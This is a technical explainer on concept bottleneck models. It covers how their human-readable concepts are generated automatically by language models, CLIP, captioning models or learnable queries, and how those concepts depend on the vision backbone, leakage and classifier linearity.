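# Automatically discovered concepts in concept bottleneck models and how they depend on the backbone

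## What a concept bottleneck model is and where its concepts come from

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first estimates how strongly each of a set of human-understandable concepts is present in an input, then predicts a label from those estimates alone. For example, a CBM for birds scores a photograph for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then picks a species from the scores. CBMs are a form of interpretable machine learning. Because the concepts are described in ordinary words, a person can follow the reasons for a prediction and correct a concept score that is wrong.

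Before concept bottleneck models (CBMs) had a name, researchers in 2009 were already classifying faces and animals using human-chosen attributes, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its present form. Interest has grown quickly since. In their survey *What’s in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count two CBM papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Much of the recent work takes its concepts from large pretrained models instead of from people, which saves much labour but raises the question of how far the concepts depend on the particular model that supplied them.

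### From a photograph to a species

Koh and colleagues write a CBM as a composition of two functions,

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)), \qquad g: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^k .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ maps it to $k$ concept scores, and $f$ maps the scores to a label. The middle layer is a bottleneck because $f$ receives information about $x$ only through the $k$ scores.

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $g$ is an image network that produces 112 raw scores, one for each attribute, and a sigmoid function turns each raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. In a photograph of a crow taken in warm evening light, the wings might look brown, so that "brown wing" gets a probability of 0.8 and "black wing" gets 0.1, while most of the other scores are right. The second function, $f$, is a single linear layer. For each species $s$ it computes $b_s + \sum_j w_{sj}\,\ell_j$, where $\ell_j$ is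 the raw score for attribute $j$, and $w_{sj}$ and $b_s$ are numbers learned in training. The model predicts the species with the largest total. Because the total is a sum, anyone can see how much each attribute contributed, and in this example the wing colour scores have raised a brown species' total above the crow's.

A person can overwrite the wrong entry in the list, which is called an intervention. Raw scores have no natural maximum, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They also correct all the wing colours together, because someone who reports a black wing has also ruled out a brown one. $f$ then recomputes its totals without any retraining, and the crow's total can now be the highest.

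Such corrections can reduce error substantially. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten clinical concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the corrections came from the datasets' own labels, which simulated an expert who never makes mistakes, rather than from human experts. In the bird data, all images of a species share the same labels, so each correction also reveals something about the correct species. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

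How well interventions work depends on how the model is trained. Koh and colleagues tried three schemes. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the true concept values and $g$ separately. A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. A joint bottleneck trains both at once on the sum of the label loss and $\lambda$ times the concept loss. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, against about 24% for the other two and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. But the independent model benefited most from interventions. If $\lambda$ is too small, a score can stop measuring the concept it is named after. For example, one joint model for the x-rays did slightly worse after it received the true concept values.

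### The trouble with hand-chosen concepts

All of this requires a list of concepts and a label for each concept on every training image. The bird dataset supplies 312 attributes for 11,788 photographs, or roughly 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, each from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. The judgements are noisy, with some workers calling a species' belly red and others calling it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. The majority vote mislabels birds whose sex or age makes them look different from the rest of their species. In medicine, the annotators have to be doctors. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) identifies the human labour of annotation as the main obstacle to scaling supervised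 CBMs.

A list can also lack a concept the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier with no concept for scales, which will struggle to recognise reptiles. The formal requirement is $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that the input $X$ should add almost no information about the label $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known. Real lists rarely meet this requirement because nobody knows in advance every concept a task needs. When concepts are missing, the model either loses accuracy or gets the missing information through the bottleneck in some other way.

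That second outcome is leakage, in which concept scores carry label information that the concepts' stated meanings do not account for. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a score $\hat{C}_i$ leaks label information when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning that it carries more information about the label $Y$ than the concept's true value $C_i$ does. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) scored handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5" in data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy from those two scores, whereas the true concept values would have allowed only a 50% guess.

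Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discover-then-Name* that specifying a concept in advance does not guarantee that the image network's features can detect it. This problem can affect even a complete and well-annotated list, whether people or a machine wrote it.

### Backbones, embeddings and CLIP

Most CBMs start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large collection of images, and usually keep its weights frozen, or unchanged. The backbone turns an image into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point or an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions or more. A concept layer then computes the scores from $z$, so $g$ consists of the backbone and the concept layer. As Knab and colleagues note, no later component can recover information that the embedding has lost. If a backbone maps black and very dark brown wings to the same point, no concept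 layer can separate them.

The backbone that matters most here is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at the company OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both write into the same space. During training it receives a batch of $N$ pairs and has to match each image with its own text. With image embeddings $u_i$ and text embeddings $t_i$, all scaled to length one, half of the loss is

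$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot t_j/\tau)},$$

and the other half does the same with images and texts exchanged. The dot product $u_i \cdot t_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is high when two arrows point in nearly the same direction. The learned number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss penalises near misses. Training thus pulls true pairs together and pushes the $N^2 - N$ false pairs apart, in batches of 32,768.

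CLIP can classify images using only the names of the classes. It embeds each name as text and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. This way, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CBMs can use the same method to score concepts. If the text is "black wings" instead of a class name, its similarity to the image serves as a concept score, and no annotator is needed.

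CLIP's training loss compares similarities within a batch, so a similarity of 0.25 does not mean a 25% chance of black wings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's images and texts lie in two separate regions of the shared space, with centres 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. It attributes this modality gap to the random starting weights of the two encoders and finds that the training loss then preserves the gap, though *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also cites experiments that count against the starting weights as the cause. A raw similarity between an image and a word means little by itself and has to be compared with other similarities. For instance, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean over the training images and divides by the standard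 deviation before using a similarity.

### Why a concept basis is usually not a basis

A CBM's concept basis is the set of concepts it uses to represent an input. Each concept is a direction in the embedding space, or a unit that responds to some pattern there. The term "basis" comes from linear algebra, where it has a stricter meaning. A basis of a $d$-dimensional space has exactly $d$ linearly independent vectors, and every point has exactly one set of coordinates in it.

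Concept bases can fail to meet this definition by having too few directions or too many. A short list, like the ten clinical concepts for the knee x-rays, leaves most of the space uncovered, so two embeddings that differ only in the uncovered part get identical scores. The dictionary that Rao and colleagues extract from CLIP has more concepts than the space has dimensions, so coordinates in it are not unique. For example, given the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ in two dimensions, the point $(1,1)$ can be written as one unit of the first plus one unit of the second, or as $\sqrt{2}$ units of the third. The usual rule is to prefer the description with few active concepts, so the explanation that a user reads depends on that rule as well as on the directions.

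Overlap between concepts matters even in short lists. For example, "black" entails "dark colour", so the two scores rise together, and $f$ can split a weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions.

When the concept layer and the classifier are both linear, the label scores are $W_f W_c z$, where $W_c$ holds the concept directions and $W_f$ the classifier's weights, so the two matrices multiply into one. Once the concept directions span the whole space, $f$ can reproduce any linear classifier on $z$, regardless of what the concepts are supposed to mean, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts were well chosen. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in several influential CBMs.

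### Three automatic routes

Knab and colleagues distinguish two jobs that annotators used to do together, semantics and grounding. Semantics means choosing the concepts and deciding what they mean. Grounding ties each concept to a pattern in the data so that a model can detect it. Automatic methods differ in which job they do first and in which pretrained model they use for it.

The most direct method is to prompt an autoregressive language model, which writes text one token at a time, for features that would identify each class. These features become the concept list, and CLIP or a similar model scores each image against each phrase. The concepts' meanings come from the language model's training text, and CLIP's shared space for images and text connects them to the images. A language model given only class names has no access to the images, so it can propose features that no camera would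 record, such as a bird's song. But the list is easy to read and replace. Tapli and colleagues mention a haematologist who could substitute her own criteria for classifying blood cells.

Concepts can also be learned as queries, without starting from words. A learnable query is a trained vector that the model compares with image features or word embeddings, and the strength of the match serves as a concept score. The pretrained model provides the space that the queries move in, and training moves them to wherever they help predict the labels. Even a useful query has no meaning that a person could check until it is anchored, which means tying the vector to something people can inspect, such as a word or an image region. The scheme of Knab and colleagues has no separate class for this approach, which does not fit neatly into either of their two orders of work because a query's direction and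 meaning can develop together.

The remaining approach extracts concepts from the backbone's own features. Rao and colleagues ran a large image collection through CLIP and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They used no labels or language model. They then named the directions using CLIP's text encoder and used the same dictionary for four classification datasets. Because the concepts are patterns that the backbone already registers, there is no concern about whether it can detect them. However, some may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity alone does not prevent this.

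How the concepts depend on the backbone therefore differs in each case. If a language model wrote the list of concepts, changing the backbone changes the scores but not the list. If the concepts are learned queries, they have to be retrained in the new backbone's space, where the same labels may favour different directions. If the concepts come from a decomposition, the candidate concepts are derived from the backbone, so a new backbone can produce a different set.

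Research so far covers only a narrow part of this range. More than 80% of the papers that Knab and colleagues survey deal with images alone, linear classifiers are by far the most common choice for $f$, and recent methods rely heavily on CLIP. Knab and colleagues also caution that automation may only replace one demanding assumption, that concept annotations exist, with another, that a well-aligned pretrained model exists. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this second assumption fails for specialised tasks, where the concepts may be hard to put into words or unfamiliar to general-purpose models. He also notes that CBMs with automatic concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. Tapli and colleagues found that earlier work had mostly used CLIP-based backbones without systematically comparing them with the alternatives.

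## Concepts written by language models and captioning models

In 2022 and 2023, Label-free CBM and LaBo established the current approach to generating concepts with language models. The two systems use different methods to choose which generated phrases to keep. Two later methods process the images first to avoid phrases that do not fit them.

### From class names to concept scores

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write the concepts. With three separate prompts, they asked it for the most important features for recognising a class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt begins with two worked examples that show the format, and these examples are the same for every dataset. The researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers because GPT-3's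 answers vary between runs.

An earlier method took its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that has no information about classes as specific as the groove-billed ani, a tropical bird. A model built from ConceptNet identified only 2.19% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 74.31% with GPT-3's phrases. On four datasets with more familiar classes, accuracy with the two sources differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

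GPT-3's raw list needs filtering. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, GPT-3 generated 177 phrases, and five filters reduced them to 142.

| Filter | What it removes | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Phrases over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | Phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to any class name | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
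| Duplicates | Phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to one already kept | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station" | 154 |
| Presence in the data | Phrases whose five best-matching images have an average CLIP score below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Learnability | Phrases that the concept layer cannot reproduce well | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The second and third filters compare phrases as text, using CLIP's text encoder together with a separate sentence encoder. The last one depends on how Label-free CBM computes its scores. It does not use CLIP's similarities as concept scores directly. Instead, it trains a concept layer on top of any chosen backbone to imitate them, so CLIP takes the place of the annotators. For phrase $t_j$, let $P_{:,j}$ be the list of CLIP's similarities between the phrase and every training image, and let $q_j$ be the list of outputs that unit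 $j$ of the concept layer gives for the same images. Training maximises

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_j,q_j)=\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\rVert},$$

where the bars denote rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters with the value 27 and an image one deviation above it with the value 1, so the images that match a phrase best dominate the comparison. If a unit's similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images, the phrase goes. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights for each one.

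The resulting model reached 71.95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network with the same backbone. On the bird dataset, it came within about 2.4 points of the ordinary network without using any of the dataset's 312 attributes.

The filters have almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 86.26% with all of them and 86.56% with none. But they do change the model's explanations. Without them, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the filters' cut-offs mostly by trial and error, looking for useful explanations.

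The filters also make the list depend on the vision models, because the fourth filter keeps only concepts that CLIP detects and the fifth keeps only those the backbone can represent. A concept can therefore be removed even when it is present in the images. For example, "legs" was removed from the CIFAR-10 list, although two of the ten classes are horses and deer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP gives low scores on such low-resolution images.

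Later work uses the same method with updated models. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of the three prompts with GPT-4 and keeps the 30-character limit. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) replaces CLIP with a version trained on medical images, allows 50 characters, and drops any phrase whose best match in the training data scores below 0.2.

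### How LaBo chooses among thousands of phrases

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, put more effort into selecting concepts. Their system, LaBo, gives GPT-3 five prompts about the look, colour, pattern and shape of each class. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents. A smaller language model, which they trained on 500 annotated examples, splits the sentences into short phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". A string search then removes class names, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower".

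LaBo then has to choose $k$ phrases for each class, 50 by default. From the candidates $S_y$ for class $y$, it looks for the subset $C_y$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{F}(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)+\beta\sum_{s\in S_y}\max_{c\in C_y}\phi(s,c).$$

The first sum rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. To compute $D(c)$, LaBo averages CLIP's similarity between phrase $c$ and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over all classes to get shares $p(y'\mid c)$ that add up to one. The score is the negative entropy of these shares,

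$$D(c)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid c)\log p(y'\mid c).$$

$D$ is 0 if the phrase matches only one class and $-\log N$ if it matches all $N$ classes equally. Suppose "black wings" has an average similarity of 0.28 to crows and 0.20 to sparrows, the only two classes. The shares are 0.58 and 0.42, and $D$ is about $-0.68$, barely above the minimum of $-0.69$. Raw CLIP similarities tend to be this close, so differences in $D$ are small and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matter. Yang and colleagues tune them separately for each dataset and each number of labelled images.

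The second sum rewards variety. It adds up the cosine similarity $\phi$ between each candidate and the closest phrase in the chosen set. Once "yellow beak" is in the set, "bright yellow bill" adds little. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. If adding a phrase also never lowers the total, a greedy search that picks the best remaining phrase at each step is guaranteed to reach a total within a constant factor of the highest possible. $D$ is never positive, so adding a phrase can lower the total, but adding $\log N$ to every $D$ prevents this without changing which set of $k$ phrases scores highest.

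With one labelled image per class, this objective gave an average accuracy of 63.0% across 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for randomly chosen phrases. Choosing the phrases most similar to the class gave only 54.6%, perhaps because those phrases repeat one another. With all the training images, the objective was only 0.7 points better than random selection.

LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores and trains only the final linear layer. When labels are scarce, that layer starts with higher weights between each class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it. With one labelled image per class, LaBo beat a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings with no concept layer by 63.4% to 51.7%. With all the labels, LaBo scored slightly lower, at 85.7% against 87.4%.

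GPT-3's knowledge thus helps most when there are few training images. On ImageNet with one image per class, replacing the largest version of GPT-3 with the smallest cut accuracy from 51.1% to 43.1%. With the full training set, both versions gave 84.0%. This is expected from the linearity problem, in which a classifier with enough concepts can do well whatever they mean. The largest version's concepts may still make better explanations, but accuracy on a large dataset would not show this.

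### Phrases that do not fit the photographs

Some of the phrases describe things that no photograph can show. One of LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for the Arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and one for the Barberton daisy is that it takes its name from a city. Human raters judged only about 5% of LaBo's top concepts non-visual, but CLIP scores every phrase against every image, so the model has no way to flag these concepts as unusable. Because CLIP learned from internet captions, it may place a sentence about breeding in Greenland close to pictures of Arctic birds in its embedding space. If so, the phrase stands in for the class name, which is a form of leakage.

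Ambiguous names cause a different error. When asked about the flower "bird of paradise", GPT-3 described birds, and when asked about "bishop of Llandaff", a dahlia, it described a bishop. Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompts, which reduced the problem but did not remove every ambiguity.

A phrase can also be visual and correct for one class but be used to explain another, because the classifier can put weight on any phrase in the pooled list. For example, LaBo's top three concepts for "horse" on CIFAR-10 include "a large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a truck.

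Long concept phrases make a model harder to correct. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *V2C-CBM*, point to LaBo's concept "small, sparrow-like bird with a streaked brown back". One score covers size, shape, colour and pattern, so a person who disagrees only about the colour cannot adjust it separately. Label-free CBM's length limit helps prevent this but excludes some detailed descriptions.

Filtering cannot add concepts that the language model left out. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 sometimes omits important features, and suggest using automatic lists together with a human expert. For medical datasets that already have concept labels, they recommend methods that use those labels.

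### Different lists from the same prompts

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompts produce a different list on each run. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They gave the three Label-free CBM prompts to a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, running each prompt twice for every class. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.7 and repeated the whole procedure five times. On average, the model wrote 26.42 unique concepts per class, of which 17.49 remained after filtering.

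To compare two lists, Shi and colleagues paired up phrases whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75, using each phrase only once. They then computed a semantic version of the Jaccard similarity,

$$J=\frac{m}{a+b-m},$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two lists. Identical lists would score 1 and lists with nothing in common would score 0. The average over the ten possible comparisons was 0.48. For two lists of equal length, that means about 65% of the phrases in each have a counterpart in the other, and roughly one phrase in three does not.

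The threshold is fairly generous, because two phrases can count as a match without being interchangeable, but some of the unmatched phrases may differ only in how specific they are. Shi and colleagues describe the overlap as moderate, with real variation in wording and level of detail. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not record a random seed for their original lists.

This variation does not show up in accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet concepts, the list went from 4,523 phrases to 4,380 and accuracy from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations for individual images changed. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both versions but contributed different amounts, and other concepts appeared in only one version. Each explanation is therefore one of several that the same method could have produced with about the same accuracy. Publishing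 the concept list along with the model at least lets others examine the same explanations.

### Choosing common words from images

V2C-CBM, by He and colleagues, does not use a language model. It starts with common English words, combines adjectives and nouns into phrases such as "black head", and adds short relations such as "made of". It must then find which of these many phrases describe the given images.

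CLIP does this in two rounds. In the first, it finds the images closest to each class name in a pool of 200,000 unlabelled images, then compares these images and their cropped and rotated copies with the vocabulary. V2C-CBM keeps the 500 phrases that come up most often for each class and discards the rest as non-visual or irrelevant. In the second round, CLIP matches each labelled training image with the nearest of these phrases, and the most frequent matches become the concepts for that image's class. The model then uses a linear classifier on the CLIP similarities, as in LaBo.

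With the same CLIP backbone and all the labels, V2C-CBM beat LaBo on eight of ten datasets, though mostly by less than half a point. The largest gains were 1.5 points on satellite images, 1.3 on textures and 1.1 on birds. With one labelled image per class, V2C-CBM averaged 57.8% and LaBo 63.0%. He and colleagues explain that a few photographs can miss a feature, such as a bird's head that is hidden, whereas GPT-3 can supply it from general knowledge.

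The concepts are shorter and mostly easier to check. For the brambling, a finch, V2C-CBM selected "black head", "brown back" and "common bird". The first two are visible, but being common is a fact about the species, so matching words with images does not exclude every non-visual phrase. For the class "ice bear", the top concepts were "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". The first is nearly the class name, which V2C-CBM is supposed to remove, and the second seems to describe a zoo. CLIP selects phrases that match the images, including their usual backgrounds.

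An experiment by He and colleagues also shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a model's words explain its predictions well. They removed every word that could describe food from the vocabulary and then classified photographs of 101 dishes. With one labelled image per class, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7%. With all the labels, the model still reached 86.3%, compared with 92.8% for the full vocabulary, even though an explanation of a dish without food words is a poor one.

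He and colleagues drew the unlabelled images from the ImageNet training set, which people had already organised around recognisable objects, and used class names to search it, so the pool is less neutral than "unlabelled" suggests. The method also ties the concept list closely to CLIP. LaBo generates phrases with GPT-3 and uses CLIP to help select among them, whereas V2C-CBM relies on CLIP for the whole selection from a general vocabulary, so a different CLIP model could produce a different list.

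### Classifying from captions

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept list with ordinary sentences, so nobody has to specify concepts in advance. A multimodal language model describes each photograph, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the descriptions alone.

For most datasets, Cagliyan and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to write five captions per image at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5. The prompt gives the model a checklist of attributes, such as colour, shape and texture, and tells it to avoid naming the category. A censoring step then replaces class names and broader group names in each caption with a neutral term such as "the object". RoBERTa, an older language model that reads text instead of generating it, learns to predict the label from each caption. The final prediction is the average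 of its outputs over the five captions.

To obtain concepts, Cagliyan and colleagues work backwards from the trained classifier. They take correctly classified training images and use the classifier's gradients to find short phrases that seem to matter. They then erase each phrase from its caption and measure the effect,

$$\Delta(w)=\max\bigl(0,\; z_y(\tilde c)-z_y(\tilde c\setminus w)\bigr),$$

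where $\tilde c$ is the censored caption, $\tilde c\setminus w$ is the same caption without phrase $w$, and $z_y$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct class. Phrases with similar meanings form clusters, one phrase represents each cluster, and the sum of its members' $\Delta$ values determines its rank.

These concepts explain the prediction less completely than the scores in a linear CBM. RoBERTa combines the words of the whole caption nonlinearly, so the effects of erasing single phrases do not add up to the prediction. If two phrases carry the same information, erasing either one alone may not change the prediction.

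The text-only classifier reached 96.4% on CIFAR-10, 76.9% on birds, 73.9% on ImageNet and 93.7% on food photographs. HybridCBM, a recent CBM with a stronger vision backbone, reached 84.3% on birds and 83.7% on ImageNet. The gap was widest on flowers, at 84.2% against 99.2%, possibly because small differences between flowers are hard to put into words.

The extracted phrases compare well with lists written by a language model. GPT-3.5 judged 92% of the extracted bird concepts relevant to their class, compared with 86% for the list used by VLG-CBM, an established CBM. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with their phrases, its accuracy with five concepts per class rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on three datasets. The gains are small, but they show that looking at the images first did not make the concepts less useful for classification.

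Cagliyan and colleagues also tested interventions. They took test images from the 20 bird classes with the most errors and added the top concept of the correct class to each caption, which raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the classifier responds to the phrases. But they chose each phrase using the correct label and did not check whether the feature was visible in the photograph, so the result does not show how much a person would help by correcting a mistaken description.

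### Can a caption leak?

Cagliyan and colleagues describe their design as leakage-free by construction. They have good reasons to expect less leakage than in a standard CBM. The classifier receives no pixels or embeddings, and the captioning model is frozen, so training cannot make it encode hidden label information in its captions. Text also has no equivalent of the fine gradations in concept scores that Mahinpei and colleagues' second network used to distinguish odd digits from even ones.

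Even so, a caption can contain label information that the visible features do not account for. Suppose a branch hides the face of a northern cardinal, a red bird with a black mask, and the captioning model recognises the species from its crest. Even if it follows the instruction not to name the bird, it can mention a black mask because cardinals have one. The classifier then receives information about the species through a feature that the photograph does not show. Censoring does not remove this information, since "black mask" is an ordinary description. String matching can also miss synonyms and alternative names. Similarly, V2C-CBM's removal of class names left "white bear", a synonym for "ice bear".

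Cagliyan and colleagues' model is a sequential bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' terms, because its classifier trains on generated captions, including their mistakes. Cagliyan and colleagues liken it to an independent bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, which resists leakage better than other designs, but an independent bottleneck trains its classifier on the true concept values. If the captioning model regularly uses a certain expression for one kind of bird, the classifier can learn to associate that expression with the bird even when it is inaccurate.

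The accuracy figures do not show whether the captions leak. The captions gave 93.7% accuracy on food, similar to the 93.2% that a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings reached in He and colleagues' experiments. The captions may describe the dishes very well, or the captioning model may recognise a dish and list its usual ingredients. Cagliyan and colleagues' main experiments do not measure leakage. When discussing their accuracy results, they call the bottleneck "leakage-resistant", which the design supports better than "leakage-free". A direct test would be to cover part of each image, such as a bird's head, and check whether the captions still describe the covered part. If they do, and the classifier relies on those descriptions, the captions are leaking.

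## Learnable queries anchored to words or image regions

Training adjusts a learnable query to help a classifier predict the labels, so the resulting direction may not mean anything to a person.

Suppose a model has one score $r$ for how red a bird is and another, $w$, for how long its wings are, and the total for some species is $3r+w$. Another model might use the scores $p=r+w$ and $m=r-w$ instead. It gets exactly the same total from $2p+m$, but nobody has a word for redness plus wing length. In general, if $W_c$ holds the concept directions and $W_f$ the classifier's weights, then for every invertible matrix $M$

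$$W_fW_cz=(W_fM^{-1})(MW_c)z.$$

The directions in $MW_c$ give the same predictions as those in $W_c$, so a loss that depends only on predictions is the same for the readable set and a scrambled one.

In HybridCBM, the model Liu, Zhang and Gu present in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, half of the concepts are fixed phrases and half are learned vectors. One version trained the vectors on bird photographs using only the label loss. A small language model then translated each vector into a phrase, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal language model, judged whether the phrases were relevant to the images. The paper reports that 0.05% were. With about 1,000 judgements, the smallest possible share above zero would be 0.1%, so the figure may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, which would make the share about 5%. Adding losses that tie the vectors to text raised the share to 46.2% and barely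 changed accuracy, which went from 84.60% to 84.54%. The fixed phrases may have kept accuracy high in both versions, but the label loss alone clearly did not make the vectors readable.

Anchoring to words restricts a learnable query to the embeddings of phrases. Anchoring to image regions leaves the query itself unrestricted but makes its score depend on particular parts of the image, which a person can look at.

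### Training vectors first and choosing words afterwards

LaBo uses 10,000 phrases by default to tell 200 bird species apart, far more than anyone would read. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, looked for a list of about 32 phrases. They asked GPT-3 for the useful visual features of each class and got a large pool of phrases, with CLIP text embeddings $T_1,\dots,T_N$. They then trained $K$ free vectors $E_1,\dots,E_K$ in CLIP's space, together with a linear classifier that predicts the class from $K$ scores, one per vector.

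The label loss alone can leave these vectors far from any text, since CLIP's images and texts lie in separate regions. Yan and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{(E_j-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(E_j-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the text embeddings and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the mean relative to that spread. If the text embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a step of 0.1 from the mean counts as 1 along the first axis and as 10 along the second. The penalty pulls the vectors towards the region where text lies, but not towards any particular phrase.

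After training, a greedy search goes through the vectors in order and replaces each one with the most similar phrase that is still unused,

$$T_j^{*}=\underset{T_i\ \text{unused}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(T_i,E_j).$$

Yan and colleagues then discard the vectors, use CLIP to compute each image's similarity to each of the $K$ chosen phrases, and retrain the linear classifier on these similarities.

With 32 phrases, this model identified 60.27% of the bird photographs correctly. With 200 phrases, it reached 63.88%, compared with 60.93% for LaBo. Most of the benefit comes from using the labels to guide the search. Choosing 32 phrases from the pool by uniform sampling gave 40.58%, and choosing those nearest the centres of 32 clusters of text embeddings gave only 32.76%. Clustering finds phrases that differ from one another, but they don't necessarily distinguish species. On CIFAR-100, where the classes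 are as different as beds and kangaroos, the learned selection reached 66.30%, only slightly more than the 64.34% from uniform sampling.

The Mahalanobis penalty helps less consistently. On the bird dataset, it added 4.4 points with 32 vectors and 3.5 with 64, but subtracted slightly under a point with 8 or 16.

Accuracy also depends on the pool of phrases. Phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the ImageNet classes gave 60.41%, as good as phrases written for the bird classes. But a pool of 440 combinations of colours, shapes and body parts, which Yan and colleagues built with ChatGPT's help, gave only 47.46%. With eight phrases, asking GPT-3 for useless features instead of useful ones cut accuracy from 31.67% to 19.64%. Short lists test the choice of words better than long ones, because with several hundred phrases even random words do about as well.

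The 32 phrases for the birds are easy to read but overlap a great deal. Six of them mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". The search cannot choose the same phrase twice, but it can choose near-synonyms. Another phrase names male mallards and then mentions their green head, so a high score for it may reflect a general resemblance to mallards rather than a green head.

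### What a vector loses when a word replaces it

In a two-dimensional example, "red crest" has the embedding $(1,0)$ and "long bill" has $(0,1)$. Training produces the vector $v=(0.8,0.6)$, which separates two birds with embeddings $x_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $x_2=(0.6,-0.8)$. The cosine similarity of $v$ is 0.8 with "red crest" and 0.6 with "long bill", so "red crest" replaces $v$.

| Direction | Score for bird 1 | Score for bird 2 |
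|---|---|---|
| Learned vector $v$ | 0.96 | 0 |
| "red crest" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The learned vector separated the two birds perfectly, but both get the same score on the phrase. Retraining the classifier cannot help, because its inputs for the two birds are now identical.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. If $t$ is the phrase's embedding and $c$ is its cosine similarity with $v$, both scaled to length one, then $v=c\,t+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,r$, where $r$ is a direction at right angles to $t$. The score for an image $x$ is

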